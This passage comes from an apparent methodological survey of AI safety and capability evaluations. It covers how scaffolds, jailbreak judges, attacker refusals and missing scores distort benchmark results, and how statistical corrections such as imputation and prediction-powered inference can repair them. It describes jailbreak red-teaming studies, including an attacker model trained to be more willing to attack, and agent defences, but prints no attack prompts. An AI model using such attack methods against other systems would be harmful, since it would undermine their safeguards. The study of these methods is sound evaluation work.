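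Two of the scaffolds lowered the overall safety score by only 0.8 points each. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The result for the tool scaffold is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the recorded runs. In the rest, the scaffold made a single call, much like asking the model directly.

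The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. The parts usually left out the multiple-choice options, so the scaffold changed both the question and how the model worked on it.

Some individual models changed much more than the average. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Those two changes average to a gain of one point, which is almost 18 points off for each model.

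In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised the sycophancy-test score, where higher is safer, by 19.6 points and the bias-test score by 4.8. The top model on the sycophancy test changed from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6. But the experiment also changed the scoring method, because software read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The models may have behaved differently, or the two scoring methods may have treated similar behaviour differently.

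Gringras also tried replacing the language-model judge on the refusal test with a simple keyword rule. That change alone would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

### Checking judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human raters on responses to jailbreak attempts. It covers 100 harmful requests, five kinds of attack and four open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The researchers first screened the responses with one automatic judge. People then used a scale from outright refusal to full compliance to rate 6,642 responses that this judge had marked as harmful. The researchers counted partial compliance as harmful. They also reviewed 90 of the hired raters' assignments and found 95% agreement.

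The screening judge flagged 6,642 responses as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, so the other 78% were false alarms. (The paper prints 78% beside the 1,437 count, but the two percentages appear to be swapped.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. Overall accuracy was roughly 51% to 59%. Making the judges stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, one judge would score a random harmful response above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

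Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. The HarmBench judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests, and up to 58% of Gemma 27B's.

The "coin flip" description applies only to difficult cases. The screening judge had already removed the responses it labeled safe, including most of the obvious refusals, which other judges would probably label correctly too. A judge's accuracy on all responses would therefore be much higher. The finding still matters because false alarms among the flagged responses inflate the attack success rate.

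The researchers corrected each reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. At the average precision of 22%, a reported rate of 80% would fall to about 17%, but the reduction varied by attack. In the paper's main example, an attack that tries many variations of a request had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

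This correction can lower an attack's estimated success rate too far. It doesn't add back the successes that the screening judge missed, which the researchers couldn't count because nobody labelled the responses it had passed as safe. It also assumes a single flagged response per request. If an attack produces five, and each independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses instead of stopping at the first. Their result is good evidence that the many-variations attack benefited from false alarms, but weaker evidence that it was the least effective.

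Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong according to the human raters. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. If its mistakes had been independent of theirs, both figures would have been 54%. Agreement is good evidence only when judges have different weaknesses. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests a weakness they share. It found that judges react to malicious-sounding language even when a response contains no useful harmful information.

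### Rankings under different judges

Changing the judge can reverse the order of two models when they are ranked by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an older test of one attack in which a rule-based judge put the rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

Rankings were more stable when Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, swapped judges in a comparison of defences. The HASTE system automatically rewrites an agent's harness to block new kinds of attack. The researchers compared two versions of it with seven other defences and with no defence. The table shows attack success rates for five of the ten entries on Agent-SafetyBench, a test of unsafe actions by agents, with ranks in brackets.

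| Defence | ShieldAgent as judge | GPT-5.6-luna as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASTE, with example attacks | 27.4 (1st) | 26.6 (1st) | 27.1 (1st) |
| Meta-Harness | 29.8 (2nd) | 32.3 (2nd) | 30.0 (3rd) |
| Safiron | 43.5 (4th) | 39.0 (4th) | 38.3 (7th) |
| LlamaFirewall | 49.5 (8th) | 40.6 (6th) | 36.6 (5th) |
| No defence | 55.8 (10th) | 50.4 (10th) | 46.0 (10th) |

The best entry and the worst two kept their ranks on Agent-SafetyBench, but the order of the entries between them changed. GPT-5.1 put five of the defences within 5 points of each other, so small differences in judging could reorder them. On a second test, which chains together actions that look harmless separately, all three judges ranked the entries in the same order except for one adjacent pair. The gaps were much larger there, with success rates ranging from below 10% to above 67%.

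The order stayed the same even though the judges disagreed considerably about individual cases. On a sample of Agent-SafetyBench tasks, pairs of safety judges agreed between 69% and 84% of the time. The large differences therefore didn't depend on one particular judge, but the judges could still be wrong, because Xiong and colleagues validated them against each other rather than against people, and judges can share mistakes.

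### Unequal exposure to attacks

Even with a perfect judge, two models' attack success rates aren't comparable if one faced fewer attacks. This can happen when testers use a language model as the attacker, because the attacker may refuse to take part. In preliminary trials for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack.

Attacker refusals can greatly lower the measured success rate. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of success and a conversation allows ten attempts. At least one attack would succeed in 65% of conversations. If the attacker refused to make 85% of its attempts, the figure would fall to about 14%, even though the target model would be no safer.

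Owiredu-Ashley trained a more willing attacker and tested it on three models, running one conversation of up to ten rounds per model for each of five harmful goals. The attacks succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, one of five with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of five with GPT-5.2. The attacker still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini, so Owiredu-Ashley warns that Gemini's 20% rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

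The warning is sound, but unequal exposure was probably not the main problem in this experiment. The round counts imply that Gemini lost three of about 41 rounds. The experiment is useful for identifying the problem but too small to rank the models, because with only five conversations per model, one more success would have changed a model's rate by 20 percentage points.

The three target models also served as the judges. They agreed on all four successes and disagreed mainly about whether a refusal was hard or soft, which didn't affect the success rate. Without human labels, however, the experiment can't show whether they shared any mistakes.

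### A benchmark with fixed attacks and judges

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) controlled exposure more tightly in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from the consortium behind AILuminate. They tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards. They sent each request plainly and then in versions rewritten with known attacks, and used the same panel of automatic judges for all of them. They also replaced invalid attack prompts, so no system avoided an attack because an attacker refused.

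Systems gave unsafe responses 11.1% of the time to plain requests and 18.7% of the time under attack. This 7.6-point difference is the benchmark's "resilience gap". The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems. It was negative for three of the five larger systems, meaning those three gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether those three recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or gave responses that the judges misread.

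The judges are a major source of uncertainty. In a comparison with human labels, they missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The 37.9% rate can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If it did, the judges would have flagged at least that share of responses even if every system were perfectly safe, but they flagged only 18.7% under attack. Putting these error rates into the correction formula from the previous section would give a negative number of unsafe responses.

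The labelled responses must therefore have been harder to judge than the benchmark's typical response. The sample contained 859 responses to only 15 requests, and one person labelled most of the responses. To correct the benchmark scores, MLCommons would need human labels for a sample of responses from the benchmark itself.

MLCommons uses relative grades to reduce the effect of judge error. It divides each system's unsafe-response rate by a reference system's rate and gives the worst grade, "Poor", when the ratio is 3 or more. But false alarms push these ratios towards 1. In the previous section's example, a threefold difference in safety appeared as a 1.3-fold one. With the safer system as the reference, the less safe system should get a "Poor" but would get a "Good".

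The systems also still differ in some ways in their exposure to the attacks. One attack used a Qwen model to write its prompts, and MLCommons later found that the same model was among the systems it was testing. The attack may work unusually well on that system, though it accounts for only about an eleventh of the results under attack. MLCommons plans to check for such overlaps before testing in its next release.

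The benchmark's scores also can't be compared with those from its earlier version, where the gap was 19.8 points. MLCommons changed the systems, requests, attacks and judges between the two versions, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that AI systems have become safer. For now, MLCommons withholds each system's results on individual hazards because it can't give margins of error that account for the judges' mistakes.

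### When to correct and when to rerun

A compiler can fix some differences with arithmetic alone. If two testers agree on every verdict but count unfinished tasks differently, the compiler can recalculate both scores under one rule. If the original responses are available, the compiler can also settle many differences between judges by rescoring all the responses with one judge, without rerunning the models. Rescoring is not enough when the judge chose the responses or decided when to stop during an attack, because a different judge would have led to different responses.

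If the responses aren't available, subtracting the average difference between two judges is risky. In the HASTE comparison, the nine entries other than Meta-Harness had attack success rates 8.4 points higher on average with ShieldAgent than with GPT-5.1. Subtracting 8.4 from Meta-Harness's ShieldAgent score predicts 21.4% with GPT-5.1, but its actual score was 30.0%. The estimate would have moved it from third place to first. A correction based on human-labelled responses from each system is safer.

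Evaluations usually need to be rerun when the harness changes, because the harness affects what the model does. Adjusting a score by the average difference between harnesses can give a badly wrong estimate. In Liu and Han's results, three of the models scored 1.5 points lower on average with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. Applying that difference to the other model, Qwen3.8, predicts 77.8%, almost 8 points above its real OpenCode score. Changes to prompts, token limits and the number of attacks carry the same risk.

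A single rerun can mislead too, so Liu and Han recommend publishing an unchanged repeat alongside every harness comparison. If a rerun is impossible, for instance because the developer has withdrawn the model, the compiler can keep scores from different harnesses in separate columns.

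## What missing-data statistics require of an imputed score

Keeping scores from different harnesses in separate columns prevents false comparisons but creates more blank cells. Statisticians have dealt with missing values for decades, mostly in surveys and medical studies, where people skip questions or drop out. Whether an estimate can safely fill a blank depends largely on why the value is missing.

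### Reasons for a gap

Statisticians usually sort missing data into three types, following Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on imputation, illustrates them with a weighing scale that sometimes gives no reading. If the batteries run out, the gaps are unrelated to the objects being weighed. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, analysts can adjust for the gaps as long as someone recorded the surface. If it fails more often with heavy objects, the remaining readings are too light on average, and the problem can be hard to notice.

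AI evaluations have all three types of missing data. Scores are missing completely at random when every cell is equally likely to be blank, for instance because an outage interrupts runs regardless of the model or the test. Scores are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on data in the table. For example, a lab might run an expensive agentic test only on models that did well on a cheap one. Weak models then have more gaps, but their scores on the cheap test account for the difference. Scores are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the missing score itself, even after allowing for everything in the table. For example, a developer might withhold a test result because it dislikes the score.

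The name "missing at random" is misleading because these gaps can follow a strict rule. Whether a result is missing at random also depends on what the table includes. Suppose a lab tries ten questions from a long test and abandons the run if the model fails them all. If the table includes the ten answers, the stopping rule depends only on observed data, and the rest of the test is missing at random. If the lab discards the answers, the rest is not missing at random, because the blank suggests a poor score that nothing else in the table accounts for.

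### Fitting only the observed scores

Epoch AI leaves out the blank cells when it fits its ability scale. The usual ways of fitting an IRT model are likelihood or Bayesian methods. Rubin showed that analysts using these methods can ignore the cause of the gaps if the scores are missing at random and the parameters that govern the gaps are separate from those that govern the scores. With enough data, the estimated abilities are then right on average, provided the IRT model describes the scores correctly.

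An invented example with six models shows how a skipped test differs from a withheld score. Each model's true score on the hard test is half its easy-test score, plus or minus five points.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test, true score | Hard test, weak models skipped | Hard test, poor scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 15 | blank | blank |
| Q | 40 | 25 | blank | 25 |
| R | 60 | 25 | 25 | blank |
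| S | 60 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| T | 80 | 35 | 35 | blank |
| U | 80 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Average of visible scores | | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Average after predicting the blanks | | | 30 | 35 |

In both cases the visible scores average 35, five points too high. When the lab skips the weak models, a straight line through the visible scores predicts 20 for both P and Q, which brings the average back to 30. When developers withhold scores that fall short of expectations, the three visible scores lie on a line that is five points too high everywhere. The predictions for P, R and T are 25, 35 and 45, each ten points above the true score.

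The second line passes exactly through every visible score, so its fit looks perfect. For the same reason, nobody can establish from the table alone that scores are missing at random. Kearns's check for links between gaps and the models' characteristics could rule out some causes, but it could not rule out that whether a score is missing depends on the score itself.

The same bias affects ability ratings, and more data doesn't remove it. Suppose a model's results on different tests imply ratings that scatter around its true rating of 150 with a standard deviation of 5, and its developer publishes only the better half. The published results average about 154. With 50 published results, the standard error is less than half a point, so the interval is narrow and excludes the true rating. Selective publication also lowers the ratings of developers who publish everything. If other developers withhold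 their poor scores on a test, the test looks easier than it is, so a poor score on it implies less ability than it should.

Even the harmless types of gap can distort a rating when the formula is wrong. Suppose a model's mathematics results imply a rating of 155 and its coding results 145, but the formula allows for only one ability. If the table contains eight mathematics scores and two coding scores, the rating is near 153, even though no one withheld any scores. A standard remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each score by one over its chance of being in the table. If mathematics tests had an 80% chance and coding tests a 20% chance, the weights are 1.25 and 5. The two subjects then count equally, and the rating is 150.

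Weighting cannot help with tests that had no chance of appearing in the data. In the six-model example, the prediction for weak models also depends on the line continuing below an easy-test score of 60, where the lab tested no models.

### Why one filled-in value understates the error

If an evaluator enters an estimated score of 32% in a results table for a 285-task test, any later calculation will treat it as the result of a full run, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. The real standard error must be larger, because the evaluator is also unsure what score a full run would have produced.

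Multiple imputation measures this extra uncertainty by filling in the missing results several times with different plausible values. With an IRT model, the evaluator draws a plausible ability and a plausible set of task difficulties, calculates the chance of success on each task the AI model never attempted, and randomly draws a success or failure with that probability. Combining those outcomes with the real ones gives one completed score. The evaluator then repeats the process with new draws.

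Suppose five rounds give 28, 31, 32, 33 and 36. These values are invented for illustration. Rubin's rules, which *Why and when multiple imputation works* derives in another section of van Buuren's book, combine them. The estimate is their average, 32, and its variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B,

where W is the ordinary sampling variance of a complete run, B is the variance between the imputed values, and m is the number of imputations. W is 2.8², or 7.84. The imputed values differ from their average by −4, −1, 0, 1 and 4. The squares of these differences add up to 34, and dividing by m − 1 gives B = 8.5. So

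T = 7.84 + 1.2 × 8.5 = 18.04,

and the standard error is the square root of that, about 4.2 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 23% to 41%, whereas treating the 32 as measured would give about 27% to 37%.

The missing data account for 57% of the variance in this example. When that share exceeds one half, the imputation model influences the result more than the model the analyst would have used on complete data, according to *Why and when multiple imputation works*. Using 50 imputations, as the book now advises, would lower the standard error only slightly, to about 4.1. The extra imputations reduce the error from using only a few random draws, but they add no information about the tasks that nobody ran.

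As a check on the method, suppose in a simpler case that the evaluator ran a random 100 of the 285 tasks and knows nothing about which tasks are harder. Sampling contributes 7.6 to the variance, chance variation in the outcomes of the other 185 tasks contributes 5.0, and uncertainty about the success rate contributes 9.2. The total gives a standard error of 4.7 points, the same as reporting the 100 tasks and imputing nothing. Imputation improves precision only when it uses additional information, such as other models' results on the unrun tasks.

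An evaluator who wants the most accurate single number should still use the best guess. In a simulation in *Imputation is not prediction*, also from van Buuren's book, best guesses had a typical error of 0.725, compared with 1.025 for random draws, but analysing the data completed with best guesses gave biased results and intervals that were too short. *Imputation Scores* (Näf, Spohn and colleagues, 2021) explains that best guesses tend to exaggerate the relationships between variables, so using them in a score table would make benchmarks look more alike than they are. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (2026) accordingly makes random draws the first of its three rules.

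The choice between best guesses and random draws affects how many models appear to cross a safety threshold. Suppose ten models each have an imputed score of 45% on a dangerous-capability test, with a standard error of 10 points, and the threshold for concern is 50%. No model crosses it if the compiler fills in the best guesses, but about three typically do if the compiler uses random draws, which is a better estimate of how many would cross it if somebody ran the test.

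For a ranking, the compiler should run the whole calculation on each completed table and report how often each model comes first. If a model is missing several scores, the compiler needs to draw them jointly, because imputed scores that rest on the same ability estimate tend to be too high or too low together, and averaging them won't cancel the error.

### Bounds and tipping points

Multiple imputation usually assumes that scores are missing at random. When they may not be, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding out more about why the values are missing, or testing how the results change under different assumptions. Someone compiling the scores can capture some of the information about why scores are missing by recording a reason for every blank, such as cost, a failed run or a developer's refusal.

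One cautious way to handle a missing score is to calculate worst-case bounds by filling the gap with the lowest and then the highest possible score. If an overall score is the average of five domains, each scored from 0 to 100, and one is missing, the bounds are 20 points apart. They require no assumption about why the score is missing, but they are often too wide to show which of two results is higher.

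In CAISI's table for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2. On a plain weighted average of the percentages, which is simpler than CAISI's own rating, GPT-5.4 mini could have from 52 to 72 points, depending on the missing score. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 63 if its imputed cyber score is taken at face value, so the bounds don't determine which model ranks higher.

A tipping-point analysis calculates how extreme a missing score would have to be to change the conclusion. GPT-5.4 mini's missing ARC-AGI-2 score would have to be above 54 for it to overtake DeepSeek V4, which scored 46 on that test. GPT-5.4 mini didn't beat DeepSeek V4 on any of the other eight tests, so a lead of more than eight points on this one is unlikely. We can therefore be fairly confident that DeepSeek V4 is ahead on this average, even without estimating the missing score.

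Model B from the first section is in a weaker position. It leads Model A with an imputed score of 32, but would lose that lead if its score were below 26. If the imputed score had a standard error of 4.2 points, as in the previous example, and everything else were certain, B would be ahead with a probability of about 92%. That figure assumes the score is missing for reasons unrelated to its value. The assumption is reasonable if an outage caused the gap, but if B's developer ran the test and kept the result private, a score six or more points below the prediction would not be surprising.

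Compilers can also narrow the bounds by stating why they think a score is missing. If they think developers withhold only disappointing results, B's missing score lies between 0 and the predicted 32, and B's average lies between 51.3 and 62. For a missing attack success rate, where higher is worse, the range is from the prediction to 100.

### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

Evaluators benefit when they can measure part of the data and predict the rest. Safety testers can often do this, because an automated judge can score every response while people have time to check only a few.

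Suppose a judge flags 30% of 1,000 responses as harmful, and people label a random 100 of the 1,000. Among those 100, the judge flags 32 and people consider 24 harmful. The judge therefore overstates the rate by 8 points, and subtracting 8 from 30 gives a corrected estimate of 22%. This is lower than the 24% that people found in the sample because the correction adjusts for the sample probably containing slightly too many harmful responses by chance, as the judge flagged 32% of the sample but only 30% of the whole set.

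Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this approach its name and extended it to medians and regressions. For an average, the formula is

estimate = average prediction + average of (measured − predicted) in the measured sample.

Survey statisticians already knew this version as the difference estimator. If the measured sample is random, an inaccurate judge makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, because the second term removes the judge's average error.

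The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the people agree on individual responses. Say the judge wrongly flagged 11 of the 100 and missed 3. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 3.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ does better by using only part of the judge's information. In this example it is

estimate = 24 + λ(30 − 32),

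where λ controls how much the judge counts. Setting λ to 1 gives 22%, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge and gives 24%. The most precise choice is about 0.6, which gives 22.8% with a standard error of 3.3 points. People would have to label about 167 responses to match that without the judge.

With the same 100 labels, the older correction formula, which uses the judge's true and false positive rates, gives 21.3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, this formula is less precise than even basic prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. With a simulated judge that was right 60% of the time, the formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. For such a judge, the formula divides by only 0.2, which multiplies every sampling error by five.

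### When some responses get more checks

Testers may want people to concentrate on the responses that the judge flagged. They can do this without bias if they know each response's chance of getting a human label. The augmented inverse-probability weighted estimator is

estimate = (1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ)],

where N is the number of responses, fᵢ is the judge's verdict on response i, Yᵢ is the human label, Rᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the response and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance of a label. Each correction counts more if the response was unlikely to get one.

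Suppose the judge flags 300 of 1,000 responses as harmful, and people label a random half of those and a random 5% of the other 700. They find 51 false alarms among the 150 flagged responses they label and one miss among the 35 unflagged ones. Each labelled response stands for 2 responses in the flagged group and 20 in the unflagged group, so the testers subtract 102 false alarms and add 20 misses. That leaves 218 harmful responses, or 21.8%. Without the weights, the average correction would be −27 points, and the estimate would be an implausibly low 3%. However, the weights make the estimate sensitive to individual labels in the small unflagged sample, where one more miss would raise it by 2 points.

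If people label only flagged responses, πᵢ is zero for all the others, and weighting cannot correct for the successes the judge missed. The human ratings in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have this limitation.

Testers sometimes have to estimate each item's chance of being labelled, πᵢ, instead of setting it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that estimators of this kind are then "doubly robust". If the labels are missing at random, the result is still right in large samples when either the estimated chances or the prediction model is correct. Standard prediction-powered inference lacks this protection because it assumes that every item had the same chance of being labelled.

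### What the correction needs

Above all, these methods need a measured sample chosen at random or with known probabilities. Song and colleagues showed this with 46,418 housing observations whose prices they knew. They hid most of the prices but made expensive homes up to ten times as likely to stay visible. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the classical analysis that used only the visible prices. A developer that picks which responses outside reviewers see could cause the same problem.

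The predictions must also be independent of the labels used to correct them. In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained a prediction model on the same homes they used for the correction. In the worst case, their 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time for three of the four quantities. A safety tester would risk the same error by adjusting a judge's prompt until its scores matched 100 human labels and then using those same labels to measure its bias. Testers can avoid this by keeping a second set of labels for the correction, or by rotating the data so that each prediction is corrected only with labels that weren't used to produce it.

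Very small samples may not be worth combining with predictions. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues report that PPI++ beats the measured sample alone only if the correlation between predictions and measurements exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of measurements. The threshold is about 0.1 for 100 measurements and 0.33 for 11.

Human labels can be wrong too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that annotators have biases, such as deferring to authority and overlooking misinformation. The corrected 22% estimates the percentage of responses these labellers would call harmful, including any mistakes they share.

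The same method could correct an imputed benchmark score for errors in the IRT model. An evaluator would run a random subset of the tasks, compare the results with the IRT model's predictions for those tasks, and adjust the overall predicted score by the average difference. The predictions would have to come from other data, such as the AI model's results on other tests. CAISI doesn't say how it chose the exercises it ran on DeepSeek V4, so outsiders can't tell whether such a correction would be valid.

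Methods for shortening benchmarks usually avoid random samples on purpose. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions that predict the full score well and overlap little with one another. They also describe an older method that uses IRT probabilities in place of results for questions that were not run. Careful selection can give better predictions than a random draw of the same size, but a question that is never selected can't reveal an error in the predictions. An evaluator could add a few random questions to check for such errors.

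None of these methods can recover a specific score that a developer has withheld in full. If evaluators run a test on a random 20 of 100 models, they can correct the predicted average for all 100, but they have no measurement to correct the prediction for any one of the other 80.

### Judges and arena rankings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, provides much of the data for recent work on these methods. A user submits a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. In the usual Bradley–Terry formula, model i beats model j with probability σ(βᵢ − βⱼ), where the βs are the models' strengths. This is the Rasch formula with the second model's strength in place of the task's difficulty.

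These votes form a very incomplete table. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) notes that popular leading models get many more comparisons than weak or new ones, and that users' interests determine the mix of prompts. The paper assumes that a few underlying abilities explain performance across topics, so results in one topic help estimate results in another. It uses inverse-probability weights to correct for the uneven coverage.

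Evaluation platforms may also choose pairs based on earlier votes, for example to separate two closely ranked models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can change the ranking when the Bradley–Terry formula is only approximately right. An unweighted fit gives more influence to the pairs that the platform shows most often, so two platforms with identical users could rank the models differently, however many votes they collected. The paper's method divides each vote's contribution by the chance that the platform would show that pair, then adds a judge's predictions for prompts without votes. It weights the judge separately for each pair, so a judge that is poor at comparing two particular models has little influence on that pair.

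Sargent and colleagues found that the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have had a true rank anywhere from 1 to 29. In their simulations, the judge's predictions allowed a platform to show costly pairs less often and cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But they proved that a platform must keep collecting votes on every pair. Because people's preferences vary, an imperfect judge can't replace their votes, and if the chance of showing a pair shrinks towards zero, the platform can no longer estimate its win rate with the usual precision.

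AI judges have so far agreed with Arena's users too rarely to greatly reduce the number of human votes needed. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same winner as the user in 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons, compared with about half for random guessing. If wins and errors are evenly balanced, this implies a correlation of about 0.37 between the judge's verdicts and the users' votes. Adding unlimited verdicts from such a judge to 100 human votes would then give about the same precision as 115 human votes alone.

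Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on three pairs of models with between 414 and 494 votes each. They treated a random 10% of the votes as known, used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. With PPI++, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

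Those corrected intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The standard formula would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 known votes alone, so the judges' hundreds of extra verdicts apparently added no precision. The correction did remove the harm from using a poor judge, which is useful if an evaluator would otherwise have trusted that judge.

New models are the hardest case because they have no human votes. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) tests a method for ranking them, using 211,209 comparisons among 20 models, of which people made 23,284. The test treated each model in turn as new by hiding all its human votes. The method's 95% intervals contained the score based on human votes for 14 of the 20 models, when about 19 would be expected. Part of the shortfall may come from errors in the human-based scores,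 which are also estimates. Another likely reason is that an LLM judge can treat a new model's style differently from older models' styles, as two judges did with Claude 2.1's refusals, and human votes on other models can't correct for that.

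## Surveys of which results go unreported

A score table rarely shows why results are missing. Surveys of what developers publish give better evidence, as do cases where someone else later ran the tests a developer had left out.

### Capability and safety results

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists which of 18 well-known tests the developers of seven leading models reported results for. Nine of the tests measure capabilities. The other nine, grouped as "responsible AI", cover bias, factual accuracy, resistance to harmful requests, manipulation, and dangerous skills such as hacking.

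| Model | Capability tests reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI tests reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported results for 57% of the capability cells and 8% of the responsible-AI cells. Four of the seven models have no responsible-AI scores, so any estimate of those scores would have to come from the models' capability results. One of the four, Grok 4.1, has no capability results either.

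The 8% is a poor measure of how much safety testing companies do. Stanford HAI notes that companies run internal evaluations and red-teaming but rarely publish results on shared tests. This table doesn't count a company's own test of jailbreak resistance, for example. Some developers also share details privately with national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Still, a comparison can only use results that are public and comparable, and there are very few. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena don't fill the gap, because they mostly test reasoning, coding and mathematics.

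Safety information is also scarce for agents, the products that companies build on top of models. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), and only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. They didn't count tests of the underlying model, so an agent built on a well-tested model can still have blank safety entries. That seems fair, since Gringras found that a scaffold can change a model's safety scores considerably. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

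*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) searched the documents that accompany open-weight models for safety terms. Their use was more closely related to who developed the model than to how popular it was. Meta's and Google's documents contained more of these terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. A document can mention safety without reporting test results, and many safety sections only warn that a model "may generate harmful content" and give no results.

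If gaps depend only on the developer, they count as missing at random once the table has a column for the developer, and imputation can account for them. But if a company never publishes any safeguard scores, there are no data on how its models' scores differ from those of other companies' models.

### Reporting over time

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, provide the best evidence on trends. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models, plus 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored the detail on seven topics from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context). These yearly averages for the release reports combine their quarterly figures:

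| Year | Models | All seven topics | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Part of the decline could come from new developers who report little, but reporting also declined within companies. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The last quarter was better, at 0.66, though it contains only 11 models.

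These topics don't include cyber or biological risks, so trends in reporting on those risks may differ. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure of openness, averaged 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

Reuel and colleagues also found that outsiders' evaluations were far more detailed than developers' own, with average scores of 2.64 and 0.77 respectively. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The researchers found outside papers by searching for each topic, so those papers nearly always included something on it, while a developer's release report scored zero on any topic it skipped.

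Ten interviews with people at model developers help explain the gaps. One interviewee said that environmental impact had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Others blamed shortages of staff and good tests. A blank in the table can therefore mean that a developer withheld a bad figure or that nobody had time to run the test.

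### DeepSeek's chosen tests and CAISI's suite

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which put it two months behind the frontier. On CAISI's suite, it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek might have chosen tests that flattered its model, the model might have seen questions from public tests during training (contamination), or the two organisations' different harnesses might have produced different results.

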